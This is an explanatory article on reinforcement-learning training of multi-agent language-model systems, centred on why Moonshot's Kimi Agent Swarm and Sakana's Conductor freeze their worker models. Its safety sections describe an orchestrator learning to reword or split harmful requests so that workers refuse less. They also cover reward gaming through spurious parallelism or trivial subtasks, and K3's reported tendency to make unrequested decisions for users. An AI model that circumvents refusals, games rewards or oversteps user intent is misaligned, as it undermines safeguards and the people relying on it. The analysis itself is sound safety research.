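# Why multi-agent language-model training pipelines freeze or co-train their worker models

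## How a system of several language models is trained

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of language models, or several running copies of one model, that work on a task together. In a common design, one model, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to other models, the workers, and combines their results. Developers also call the orchestrator a planner, lead agent or main agent, and the workers subagents or executors. Such systems handle research questions, programming jobs and other work too broad for one model to complete step by step.

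In early systems, developers gave each model written instructions describing its role and did not train it further. Training these systems by reinforcement learning is newer. It changes the orchestrator's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, and developers must decide whether to train the workers' weights too or keep them fixed. Developers have done both. The choice affects the cost and stability of training. It may also affect whether the workers keep the refusals and other safe behaviour they learned in earlier training, though it is far from clear that this has influenced developers' decisions.

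### One question, three workers

Suppose a user asks whether Finland, Norway or Sweden first gave women the vote in national elections. The orchestrator writes three instructions, one for each country. Each worker receives its instruction in a fresh context (the text a model takes as input), searches the web, reads the results and returns a short report with a date. The orchestrator reads the three reports and answers "Finland". A single model could answer this question alone, but a small example makes each part of the system easier to follow.

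Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a deployed product of this kind, in which a lead agent typically starts three to five subagents in parallel. On the company's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes) as ordinary chats.

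The results depended heavily on how the orchestrator worded its instructions. When the lead agent told its workers simply to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Similarly, in the suffrage example, a worker given only the words "women's suffrage, Norway" might answer 1907, when some women got the vote, or 1913, when all did. Anthropic's engineers addressed such failures mainly by rewriting prompts. Another way is reinforcement learning, which uses a score on the result to gradually change how the orchestrator delegates.

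### From rollouts to new weights

The older way to teach a model a skill is to have it imitate worked examples. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that for tasks such as writing a research report, complete worked examples are extremely expensive and often infeasible for people to produce. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge the model's own attempts. It runs as a loop of four steps.

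The trainer first samples several attempts at the same question from the system. The attempts can differ because a language model draws each token from a probability distribution. One complete attempt by the whole system is called a rollout. In the example, a rollout contains the orchestrator's three instructions, the workers' searches and reports, and the final answer.

The training pipeline next scores the result. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and ignores the quality of the instructions and reports. Calculating this reward takes little computation, since a short program can compare "Finland" with a reference answer.

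The third step turns rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage is how much better it scored than a baseline, and it sets the size and direction of the change to the weights. An earlier method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network that learns to predict rewards. That network is typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which drops the second network and compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. For a rollout *i* in the group:

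advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the system attempts the suffrage question four times and gets it right twice, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two correct rollouts get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and the two wrong ones get (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1.

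These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of rollouts, four. The other textbook version divides by one fewer, three, and gives about ±0.87. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which version it uses, and *OR Else* (2026), a later paper on policy optimization, lists this convention among the choices that affect the estimate. Some trainers do not divide by the standard deviation. The training objective in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report on one of its models, only subtracts the mean, which here would give ±0.5.

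Dividing by the standard deviation matters more when a group's successes and failures are unevenly split. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division produces larger advantages for questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

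In the last step, the trainer updates the weights to make tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO limits this update in two ways. First, it clips the change, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. With a limit of 20%, if a token in a successful rollout had a probability of 0.10, raising it past 0.12 brings no further improvement. Second, GRPO adds a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The updated model then generates new rollouts, and the loop repeats.

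GRPO is simpler than PPO but can be less stable. *Search-R1* (2025), which trained a single model to use a search engine, found that GRPO learned faster than PPO but that its rewards collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable. Even so, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey by an independent researcher, describes GRPO as the default in most of the multi-agent papers it collects.

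### One score for many decisions

With an outcome reward, the original GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. This is crude but workable when a model solves a mathematics problem alone. A multi-agent rollout, however, contains decisions by several agents, and the reward alone is not enough to determine which of them mattered. The system can answer "Finland" correctly even if the Norwegian worker returned the wrong year, or fail even if the orchestrator gave sound instructions. Working out which agent's decisions caused the reward is called credit assignment.

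Averaging over many rollouts helps, because good instructions succeed more often than bad ones even when workers are unreliable. But Zhang argues, without a proof, that the signal about any single decision gets harder to separate from noise as rollouts grow longer. And if the orchestrator always starts three workers, even a large number of rollouts can't show whether it would have answered correctly with none.

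Trainers can score intermediate steps as well as the result. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this, using a separate model to grade each step of the reasoning. Such rewards are denser, but Zhang warns that a model can learn to exploit each extra score without doing the task better. Trainers can also shrink the problem by reducing the number of agents that learn.

### What freezing a worker means

A frozen worker is one whose weights do not change while the orchestrator trains. The mechanism is easiest to see in a single model that uses a search engine. *Search-R1* adds the retrieved passages to the model's context, where they influence everything the model writes afterwards. The rollout therefore contains both the passages and the model's own words. The trainer uses loss masking, which marks each token with a 1 if the model generated it and a 0 if it came from the search engine, and computes the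 update only over the tokens marked 1. Without loss masking, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), training would push the model to predict text it did not generate.

*Search-R1* trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the mask and tested both versions on seven question-answering benchmarks. The version trained with the mask did better on all seven, with an average exact-match score of 0.431 against 0.343.

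The orchestrator reads a frozen worker's report as part of its context and responds to it, but training updates exclude the worker's tokens. *Kimi K2.5* trains an orchestrator with frozen workers and treats their outputs as "environmental observations". If a rollout succeeds, the orchestrator becomes more likely to write similar instructions, while the worker does not change.

A worker differs from a search engine in that it is itself a language model, and it can misread an instruction, invent a date or refuse. Freezing the worker fixes the probability of each reply to a given instruction, but the replies it gives still change during training because the orchestrator keeps changing its instructions.

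In co-training, the update also includes the tokens that the worker generated in its own context, which are its search queries, reasoning and report. The reward for the final answer then changes the worker's behaviour as well as the orchestrator's.

### Four arrangements

Published systems set up the workers in four ways.

| Arrangement | The workers | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| API-only workers | Closed models that the trainer can query over a provider's interface but cannot modify | The orchestrator's |
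| Frozen workers whose weights the trainer holds | Models that the trainer could update but leaves alone, such as a checkpoint (a saved copy from one point in training) of the developer's own model | The orchestrator's |
| Shared weights | The same model as the orchestrator, under a different prompt | The single set, and so the behaviour of every role |
| Separate policies trained together | Models with trainable parameters of their own | The orchestrator's and the workers', each set by its own updates |

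The first two rows update the same models. Zhang sorts training methods by which models receive updates, and calls training only the orchestrator, with the workers frozen, the cheapest regime and the most common in practice. (The survey rests on a hand-picked collection of papers, so "most common" is an informed impression rather than a count of the field.) The two rows still need to be separated to find out why developers freeze workers, because a developer who rents a closed model has no weights to update, and so its frozen state is not evidence of a preference. Only a developer who holds the weights and leaves them unchanged has made a choice that needs explaining.

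Shared weights and frozen copies can also look alike at the start, since in both cases the orchestrator and worker may begin as the same model. From the first update, training changes the orchestrator but leaves a frozen worker as it was. With shared weights, an update computed from the orchestrator's tokens also changes the model that does the searching. Separate policies let each role specialize but require storing and updating more than one model. Both forms of co-training can also become unstable under plain GRPO, which Zhang gives as one reason to train the orchestrator alone.

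Freezing the workers saves only the work of computing and applying their updates. Frozen workers still have to run, search and write in every rollout, and a group of eight rollouts per question takes eight times as much of this work as a single rollout.

### Why the choice could matter for safety

A worker usually starts multi-agent training with refusals and other safe behaviour that it learned in earlier safety training. An outcome reward for correct answers does not measure this behaviour, so updates that make a worker better at finding dates could also weaken its refusals without affecting the reward. The KL penalty discourages the worker from moving away from its earlier behaviour, but the trainer computes the penalty on the training tasks, which may include no harmful requests.

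Freezing removes that risk to the worker because its weights do not change, but the orchestrator's instructions to the worker can still change. Anthropic observed in its prompted research system that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved, and training changes the orchestrator continually. An orchestrator could, for instance, learn to phrase its instructions so that workers refuse less often, because rollouts with refusals tend to score 0. It could also divide a harmful request into parts that each look harmless, so that a worker that would have refused the whole request sees only its own part.

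## Kimi Agent Swarm: an orchestrator trained over frozen workers

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, froze the worker models when it trained Agent Swarm, a mode of Kimi K2.5 in which the model divides a task among as many as 100 workers. Moonshot had the workers' weights and could have trained them too. In its February 2026 technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, it gives two reasons for freezing them, neither of which concerns safety.

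Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and uses roughly 32 billion of them for each token. As an orchestrator, it can search the web, open pages and run code itself, and it also has two tools for delegating. One lets it create a type of worker by choosing a name and writing a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the worker's context. The other lets it send that worker an assignment, which the worker answers with a single message. For the suffrage question, the orchestrator could create an "election historian" and send it three assignments at once, one for each country.

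Moonshot trains the orchestrator with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The orchestrator learns whether and when to delegate, and to how many workers; their roles and number are not set in advance. The frozen workers run on "fixed intermediate policy checkpoints", copies of the model that Moonshot saved partway through training.

To save computation, Moonshot began with small workers and later switched to larger ones. It does not give their sizes or say when it switched. A checkpoint of K2.5 is as large as K2.5 itself, so the small workers presumably came from smaller models. The technical report describes the larger workers as frozen too and mentions no later stage in which Moonshot trained them, although Zhang's label for this schedule, "frozen-then-joint", suggests there was one.

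The training tasks included no instruction to delegate, but they favoured it because a single agent working step by step would struggle to finish them within its limit on steps and tool calls. Some tasks needed many independent sources at once, others needed several lines of reasoning that were combined only at the end, and others involved long documents or large batches of downloads.

### The two reasons for freezing

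The first reason is that credit assignment is ambiguous, since the score for the final answer does not indicate which workers performed well.

Suppose the system attempts the suffrage question four times, with three workers per attempt, and succeeds twice. Moonshot's objective only subtracts the group's mean reward, so each success gets an advantage of +0.5 and each failure gets −0.5. If Moonshot co-trained the workers on the same outcome reward, every token they wrote would receive the advantage in the last column.

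| Rollout | Workers' reports | Final answer | Reward | Advantage of every worker token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three correct | Finland | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Norwegian date wrong (1915), other two correct | Finland | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Finnish date wrong (1917), other two correct | Norway | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | All three correct, but the orchestrator misreads them | Sweden | 0 | −0.5 |

In rollout 2, training would reinforce the worker that gave the wrong date for Norway, because its mistake happened not to affect the answer. In rollout 3, two workers reported correct dates, and training would make those reports less likely. Rollout 4 is worse because training would penalize three correct reports for the orchestrator's error.

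Ten of the twelve reports in the group are correct. Five of those ten receive +0.5 and five receive −0.5, so their average advantage is zero. The two wrong reports also average zero, so the workers would learn nothing from these four rollouts about getting dates right. Averaging over thousands of questions would produce a useful signal, but the trainer would have to run all those rollouts. The objective also averages over tokens, so a long report affects the weights more than a short one, whatever its quality.

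Frozen workers receive no updates, so the last column of the table no longer applies to them. The orchestrator can still be credited or blamed wrongly. In rollout 3, its tokens receive −0.5 even though it may have written good instructions and read the reports correctly. A vague instruction may have caused the Norwegian mistake in rollout 2, but the orchestrator's tokens still receive +0.5. However, because the worker stays the same throughout a training stage, the orchestrator can learn which wordings tend to get good reports from it.

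Moonshot's second reason is training instability. It does not explain the mechanism, but a plausible one is that the orchestrator and the workers would each be adapting to the other while both keep changing. For example, the orchestrator might learn to give short instructions, and an update might then make the workers worse at following them. The orchestrator would adjust its instructions in response, which would change what the workers are trained on.

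Stability was a concern for Moonshot even without trained workers. Its objective clips more strictly than GRPO, ignoring any token whose probability has moved outside a set range in either direction since the model generated it. Moonshot reports that this stricter rule was essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls, which would make reluctance to train more models at once understandable.

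Moonshot writes in *Kimi K2.5* that freezing the workers leads to more robust convergence, but the paper includes no run with trained workers, no comparison of learning curves and no estimate of how much worse co-training would be. The argument about credit assignment is sound without such evidence, while the stability claim is an engineering judgement that may draw on unpublished results.

### Paying the orchestrator to delegate

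A reward for correct answers alone may not teach the orchestrator to use its frozen workers. Early in training, it gives them poor instructions and gets poor reports back, so it tends to score higher when it does all the work itself. Training then makes delegation rarer, which leaves fewer examples from which the orchestrator could learn to delegate well. Moonshot calls the result serial collapse, in which the orchestrator behaves like a single agent even though it has workers available.

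PARL counters this with a reward in three parts:

reward = λ₁ × *r*(parallel) + λ₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(perf)

The last term measures the quality of the final result. The first rewards the orchestrator for starting workers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two extra terms.

The orchestrator can collect the reward for starting workers by launching dozens of them without dividing the task sensibly. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism. The middle term, *r*(finish), is meant to prevent it by rewarding the share of assigned subtasks that workers complete.

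In an invented example, both extra terms have a weight of 0.2, and each equals 1 when the orchestrator starts workers and they all finish, and 0 when it starts none. The orchestrator attempts a hard question four times and gets it wrong each time. Only one attempt starts any workers, and they all finish. The rewards are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.1 gives the attempt that delegated an advantage of +0.3 and the others −0.1 each. With an outcome reward alone, all four rewards would be 0 and the orchestrator would learn nothing from these attempts.

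The same terms become harmful later in training. If the orchestrator answers an easy question correctly twice, once alone and once with workers, the rewards are 1.0 and 1.4. The mean is 1.2, so the attempt without workers gets an advantage of −0.2 and the other gets +0.2. Training would then push the model to use workers it did not need. Moonshot therefore gradually lowers both weights to zero during training. By the end, the reward depends only on the quality of the result, so both attempts score 1 and both advantages are zero.

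Annealing also limits the damage from loopholes in *r*(finish). An orchestrator could raise its completion rate by assigning trivial subtasks, but this earns it no extra reward once λ₂ reaches zero. It is hard to judge how serious this problem was, because Moonshot has not published the formulas for the two extra terms or the values of the weights. Zhang also notes that the full algorithm is not public and that this limits attempts to reproduce it.

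### Counting the longest branch

Moonshot also changed how it counts work. A conventional limit on total steps would treat ten workers taking ten steps each as equal to one agent taking a hundred, and so would give no credit for the time saved. PARL uses critical steps, a measure based on the critical path in parallel computing, the chain of operations that determines when a job can finish. It divides a rollout into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, and any workers it starts run side by side:

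critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three workers, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage takes 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps, because the orchestrator waits for the slowest worker. If it divides the same work more evenly, so that the workers take 18, 17 and 17 steps, the stage takes 1 + 18 = 19 critical steps. The workers take 52 steps in total in both cases, but the second division reduces the critical steps by almost 40%.

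A limit on critical steps therefore trains the orchestrator to look for the slowest branch and split it, since starting more workers helps only if it shortens that branch. The limit still favors speed after the rewards for delegation have been phased out, when the outcome reward alone would be the same for a fast success and a slow one.

Critical steps measure delay and mostly leave out total computation. In the balanced example, adding a fourth worker that takes 15 steps leaves the count at 19 but raises the workers' total from 52 steps to 67. The count would be the same even if that worker only repeated what another was doing. A step also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time, since a tool call may return at once or wait for a slow website.

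### Results against a single agent

Moonshot compared Agent Swarm with K2.5 working alone on three benchmarks. BrowseComp questions have answers that take a long search to find. WideSearch tasks involve collecting many items of information, and the item-level F1 score combines the share of collected items that are correct with the share of required items that were found. Moonshot designed the third, an internal benchmark of large searches, downloads, document reading and long-form writing, to reward parallel work.

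| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | Agent Swarm | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | +17.8 |
| WideSearch (item-level F1) | 72.7 | 79.0 | +6.3 |
| Internal swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 | +16.7 |

The BrowseComp gain is probably smaller than it looks. The single agent scored 60.6 with no way to free up its context, and Moonshot counted any task that outgrew the 256,000-token window as a failure. Moonshot also tested the single agent with its accumulated history discarded whenever the context passed a threshold. This closed most of the gap without any workers, raising the single agent's score to 74.9, 3.5 points below the swarm's.

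This fits Moonshot's description of the swarm as a form of context management. Each worker keeps its search results in its own context and returns only what the orchestrator needs, so the orchestrator can cover far more material than would fit in one context window. Workers also increase the total number of steps available. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps, and each worker it started could take up to 100.

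These comparisons show that K2.5 does better with workers than without them. They don't show how much PARL contributed, because *Kimi K2.5* doesn't test the same workers under an orchestrator without this training. In the paper's showcase example, K2.5 analyzed 24 hours of video-game footage by starting 32 workers, one for each file. This doesn't show PARL's contribution either, because K2.5's recorded reasoning cites instructions in a configuration file to use parallel workers for large videos.

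Moonshot measured how long each system took to reach a given score on WideSearch. The swarm was 3 times as fast at a target of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at 70%. Between those targets, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that value. The technical report presents this as execution time. In the launch post for *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot describes the same 3 to 4.5 times as a reduction in minimum critical steps, which translates into "up to" 4.5 times less waiting. The higher figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the speedup a user would notice.

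*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside benchmark, gives a more mixed picture of the orchestrator. It had various models direct groups of workers and measured how many workers ran at once and how much time the parallel work saved. K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. According to *SwarmBench*, the time saved depended on whether the orchestrator avoided idle waiting and repeated work. A count of critical steps can miss repeated work. Qwen3.5, a model from another developer, also ran many more workers at once than most of the field, so a high number need not result from PARL.

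### Which weights run as workers after release

The workers are frozen during PARL, but that does not establish which weights Agent Swarm uses when a user starts it today. This distinction matters for any argument that freezing preserves a worker's safety training.

During PARL, the intermediate checkpoint, A, serves as the worker while the orchestrator's weights change. After all training ends, Moonshot releases a final model, B, which has learned to delegate. B could direct workers that still run on A, or it could direct copies of itself. In the second case, the deployed workers would run on weights that no worker used in training, because those weights include every update from PARL and any other reinforcement learning done after Moonshot saved A.

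Moonshot does not specify which arrangement it uses. *Kimi K2.5* describes the workers in its tests as "K2.5-based", which fits either. But the release offers only one post-trained checkpoint for download, with no separate worker model, so anyone who builds a swarm from that download alone will run both the orchestrator and the workers on B. The workers in such a swarm were frozen only in the sense that training did not compute updates from the workers' own tokens.

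As with shared weights, updates from the orchestrator's tokens can still change how the model behaves as a worker. For example, training the model to delegate more readily might make it slightly more or less inclined to refuse assignments as a worker. The K2.5 report doesn't include a measurement of this effect. Moonshot, or anyone else with checkpoints A and B, could measure it by giving both the same harmful assignments in the worker's role and comparing their refusals.

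The objective does little to keep the final model close to its starting point. Moonshot's penalty compares the model with the previous policy, the version that generated the current batch of rollouts, whereas GRPO's KL term usually compares it with the model as it was before this stage of training. Moonshot's penalty keeps each update small, but small changes in the same direction can add up because the comparison point moves with the model. If refusals weakened a little in each update, this penalty would not restore them.

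### What Moonshot reports about safety

*Kimi K2.5* contains no safety evaluation of the swarm or of the model by itself. It reports no refusal tests and no red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The closest result is a score of 41.3 on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models find known vulnerabilities in open-source software from a short description. Moonshot presents the score as evidence of skill in security analysis, but does not discuss how an attacker could use that skill, whether with one model or with 100 workers.

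For open-ended tasks, Moonshot has other models grade K2.5's output against the company's own criteria. The examples it lists include helpfulness, relevance, a suitable level of detail, visual quality and strict adherence to instructions. Avoiding harm is not among them, although the list may be incomplete and Moonshot may have trained refusals at another stage.

One part of the PARL reward, *r*(finish), could add to the orchestrator's incentive to word its instructions so that workers refuse less often. A worker that refuses its assignment has presumably not completed it, so while λ₂ is above zero, *r*(finish) would reward the orchestrator for avoiding refusals. The orchestrator could do this by dropping harmful subtasks, which would be a good outcome. But it writes the worker's system prompt as well as its assignment, so it has considerable freedom to reword those subtasks instead. Moonshot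 doesn't report how it counted refusals, or whether any occurred in training.

The published case for freezing K2.5's workers is based on credit assignment and training stability. Moonshot offers no data on whether freezing affected safety, though none of this shows that the workers are unsafe.

### K2.6 and K3

Moonshot kept PARL for the next version, Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the method lets K2.6 run up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps. The page describes the product but gives no new information about how Moonshot trained the orchestrator or which weights the workers use. Zhang therefore treats K2.6 as evidence of larger deployments, not as a second, independent result about training.

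It is less clear whether Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was trained with frozen workers. It is much larger than K2.5, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). It can still delegate, and the launch post (Kimi, 2026) describes an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 workers running at once. But the post mentions neither PARL nor frozen workers, and it gives no separate scores for a swarm. On BrowseComp, K3 scored 90.4 with a million-token window and no context management, compared with 78.4 for K2.5's swarm. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the gain to the window alone, but a larger window reduces the need for workers to keep search results out of the orchestrator's context.

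*Kimi K3*, Diogenes's outside notes on the technical report, describes a different training pipeline. Moonshot first used reinforcement learning to produce nine expert models, which differ in subject area and in how much they reason. It then combined them by distillation, in which a single student model generates its own text and the experts' evaluations of that text guide its training. The notes do not mention PARL, but a summary can easily leave out one component, so the omission is weak evidence that Moonshot abandoned it. If one of the nine experts did learn to direct frozen workers, distillation would still have given the released model new weights, so the worker used in training would differ more from the worker in use than it did in K2.5.

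The K3 launch post contains no safety evaluation, though Diogenes lists a test of cyber capabilities among the technical report's results. In the post, Moonshot warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small obstacle or an unclear request. Moonshot attributes this to training on long and difficult tasks, and recommends writing explicit limits into the system prompt or a configuration file. In a swarm like K2.5's, the orchestrator writes the workers' system prompts, so these limits would reach the workers only if the orchestrator or the surrounding software passed them on.

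## The Conductor: a manager trained over workers it can reach only through an API

Sakana AI, a Japanese research company, used reinforcement learning to train the Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes instructions for much larger worker models and decides which of them can read one another's work (Nielsen, Cetin et al., 2025, *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*). Sakana could not train the strongest of these workers because they were closed models that it could only query through their providers. Moonshot, by contrast, had the weights of Kimi's workers but chose not to train them.

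Its pool had seven workers. Three were the closed models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The other four came from open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters: Gemma 3, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3, used once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. Sakana could have trained the open workers but left them frozen too, and Nielsen and colleagues do not discuss training them. Memory requirements may be enough to explain the choice. They trained the Conductor on two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, whereas fully training a 32-billion-parameter model takes around 500 GB by a common rule of thumb.

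### One rollout

Given a question, the Conductor reasons in text and then writes a plan of up to five steps as three lists of equal length. One list names the worker for each step, another contains the instructions, and the third, the access list, sets which earlier instructions and answers each worker can read.

One programming problem in the paper is to count the stretches of a list that contain every distinct value in the list. The Conductor assigned worker 2 to develop an efficient algorithm and worker 0 to implement it in Python. Worker 2 had an empty access list, and worker 0 could read everything that came before.

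Ordinary software reads the three lists and calls the workers in order. The last worker's output becomes the answer. Unlike Kimi's orchestrator, the Conductor writes the whole plan before any worker starts and never reads the workers' reports. Its context therefore contains no worker text for the trainer to mask.

The reward has three levels:

- 0 if the software cannot read the lists
- 0.5 if the plan runs but the final answer is wrong
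- 1 if the final answer is right

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages. If four attempts receive 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Once the Conductor reliably produces readable lists, the only rewards are 0.5 and 1, which have the same effect as 0 and 1 after GRPO's normalization. The trainer then updates the Conductor's weights using the tokens the Conductor wrote, both its reasoning and the lists.

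Training took 200 updates on a set of 960 problems. Each update used 64 attempts at each of four questions. Nielsen and colleagues credit the strong workers for this speed. A small model working alone would fail many hard questions on every attempt, leaving GRPO no differences in reward to learn from, but a small model directing GPT-5 succeeds on some of them.

The workers appeared to the Conductor only under numbered labels, such as "Model 0". The labels were meant to make it try every worker instead of relying on what it had already learned about well-known model names. It had to learn each worker's strengths from the rewards. For competitive programming, it came to use Gemini and Claude as planners and GPT-5 to write the final code.

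### Scores against the best single worker

With every model allowed its full reasoning budget, the Conductor beat the best of its workers on all seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best single worker | Conductor | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | GPT-5, 99.0 | 99.4 | +0.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | GPT-5, 93.5 | 94.1 | +0.6 |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | GPT-5, 42.2 | 44.8 | +2.6 |
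| LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPT-5, 82.9 | 83.9 | +1.0 |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | GPT-5, 90.8 | 93.3 | +2.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37.5 | 37.9 | +0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84.8 | 87.5 | +2.7 |

Some of these margins are tiny. AIME25 has 30 questions, so a 2.5-point margin is less than one question, and the BigCodeBench gain is about half a question out of 148. The GPQA Diamond gain is larger, at roughly five questions out of 198. The consistency of the gains across benchmarks is better evidence than any single result.

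The Conductor's lead over the best single worker is larger when each worker can write only 4,096 tokens and reasons as little as possible, as during training. Across the first four benchmarks in the table, the Conductor averaged 72.4 and the best single worker, Gemini, averaged 64.1. Part of that advantage comes from extra computation, since a typical plan calls three workers. When Nielsen and colleagues gave Gemini five times the token limit, its average rose to 67.6.

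They also tested whether training the orchestrator had helped, a comparison that *Kimi K2.5* lacks. They replaced the Conductor with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not been trained as an orchestrator, limited it to the three closed workers, and let it retry whenever its plan had the wrong format. Gemini averaged 71.6 on four benchmarks and the Conductor averaged 75.6. Most of the difference came from LiveCodeBench, where Gemini scored 70.3 and the Conductor 83.9, but the Conductor had trained on an older version of that benchmark. The two tied on AIME25, and Gemini led by 0.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Training thus made a 7-billion-parameter model about as good an orchestrator as a frontier model, and much better on kinds of problems it had seen in training.

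The wording of the instructions affected performance, as did the choice of worker. When the researchers retrained the Conductor to choose workers and access lists but sent every worker the same sentence, "Solve the user question", its LiveCodeBench score under the token limit fell from 64.3 to 58.6. The other three scores fell by less than a point.

### Random pools and a Conductor that calls itself

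A user may not want to pay for all three closed models, or may have access to only some of them. Nielsen and colleagues therefore briefly trained the Conductor again, with a random subset of the workers for each question. With only the closed workers, the retrained model performed as well as the original. With only the open workers, which the original had rarely used, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the token limit.

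In another variant, the Conductor can name itself as a worker. It then receives its earlier plan and the resulting answer, and can either write a new plan or accept the answer by returning three empty lists. Training this variant took 20 further updates. Scores rose from 37.8 to 40.0 on BigCodeBench (about three questions) and from 81.3 to 82.3 on GPQA Diamond (about two questions), but did not change on AIME25. On BigCodeBench, where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, the second plans relied more on Claude and Gemini.

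In this variant, the pool includes the model being trained, so one member is no longer frozen. That model only reviews the first attempt and plans, while the frozen workers still solve the parts.

### What an API withholds and what it adds

To update a worker, a trainer needs gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight to make a given output more or less likely, and computing them requires the weights. GRPO also needs the probability of each token the worker wrote, before and after the update. A closed model's API usually returns only text, or text with the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

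Without the probabilities, it is also harder to notice when a worker changes. If a provider's update raised the chance that a model refuses some instruction from 5% to 20%, a customer with the full probabilities could see the shift almost at once. A customer who sees only text would have to send the instruction many times and count refusals.

Dated versions reduce this problem. OpenAI offers GPT-5 under a fixed name that includes its release date, though a provider could still adjust the filters around a model without changing the name. Providers also retire fixed versions. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, about a year after the Conductor paper. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. An open worker remains available for as long as someone keeps a copy.

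Retiring a worker is a particular problem for an orchestrator that identifies its workers only by number. If Sakana gave GPT-5's number to a newer model, the Conductor would keep assigning it the jobs that suited GPT-5. Training on random pools of workers helps when a worker is missing, but it gives the Conductor no information about what a replacement can do.

API access also adds a fee for every call. The Conductor made 51,200 attempts during training. In tests under the same token limits, one question cost about 2.4 cents on average, which suggests a total of around $1,200, although the mix of workers changed during training. That is modest for a research project, but the training questions needed no web searches and the workers' answers were short. Kimi's long research tasks would cost far more per attempt.

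Each call also passes through the provider's safeguards. The provider can filter requests and answers, monitor for misuse and close accounts, and the orchestrator's trainer can't disable these safeguards.

### Fine-tuning a closed model

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them its weights, so a worker reached only through an API can sometimes still be trained, though this option is shrinking. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service that samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with a grader written by the customer, and updates the model toward the higher-scoring answers. As of May 2026, the service supported only o4-mini. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model on example answers, covered three versions of GPT-4.1. Neither service was offered for GPT-5.

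In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organizations that had not used it before, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. According to Tessl (2026), which sells AI coding tools, enterprise customers can still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

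Even where it is available, this kind of tuning service is a poor fit for co-training. The customer uploads a fixed set of prompts, but in co-training the worker's prompts are the orchestrator's instructions, which change as the orchestrator trains. A developer could alternate between training the orchestrator and tuning the worker on its latest instructions, but each round would need a new job on the provider's schedule.

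The provider would also check the worker's safety. As of March 2025, Microsoft screened training data on its Azure platform for categories such as violence and self-harm, and stopped the job if it found content above a set severity. It also tested the trained model for harmful responses before making it available. Developers on the OpenAI community forum have reported jobs that failed because of an unsafe training file or unsafe outputs. In a March 2026 report there, a job stopped with an internal error during an evaluation called "refusals_v3", which suggests that OpenAI tests whether tuned models still refuse. A developer who trains an open worker can skip such tests.

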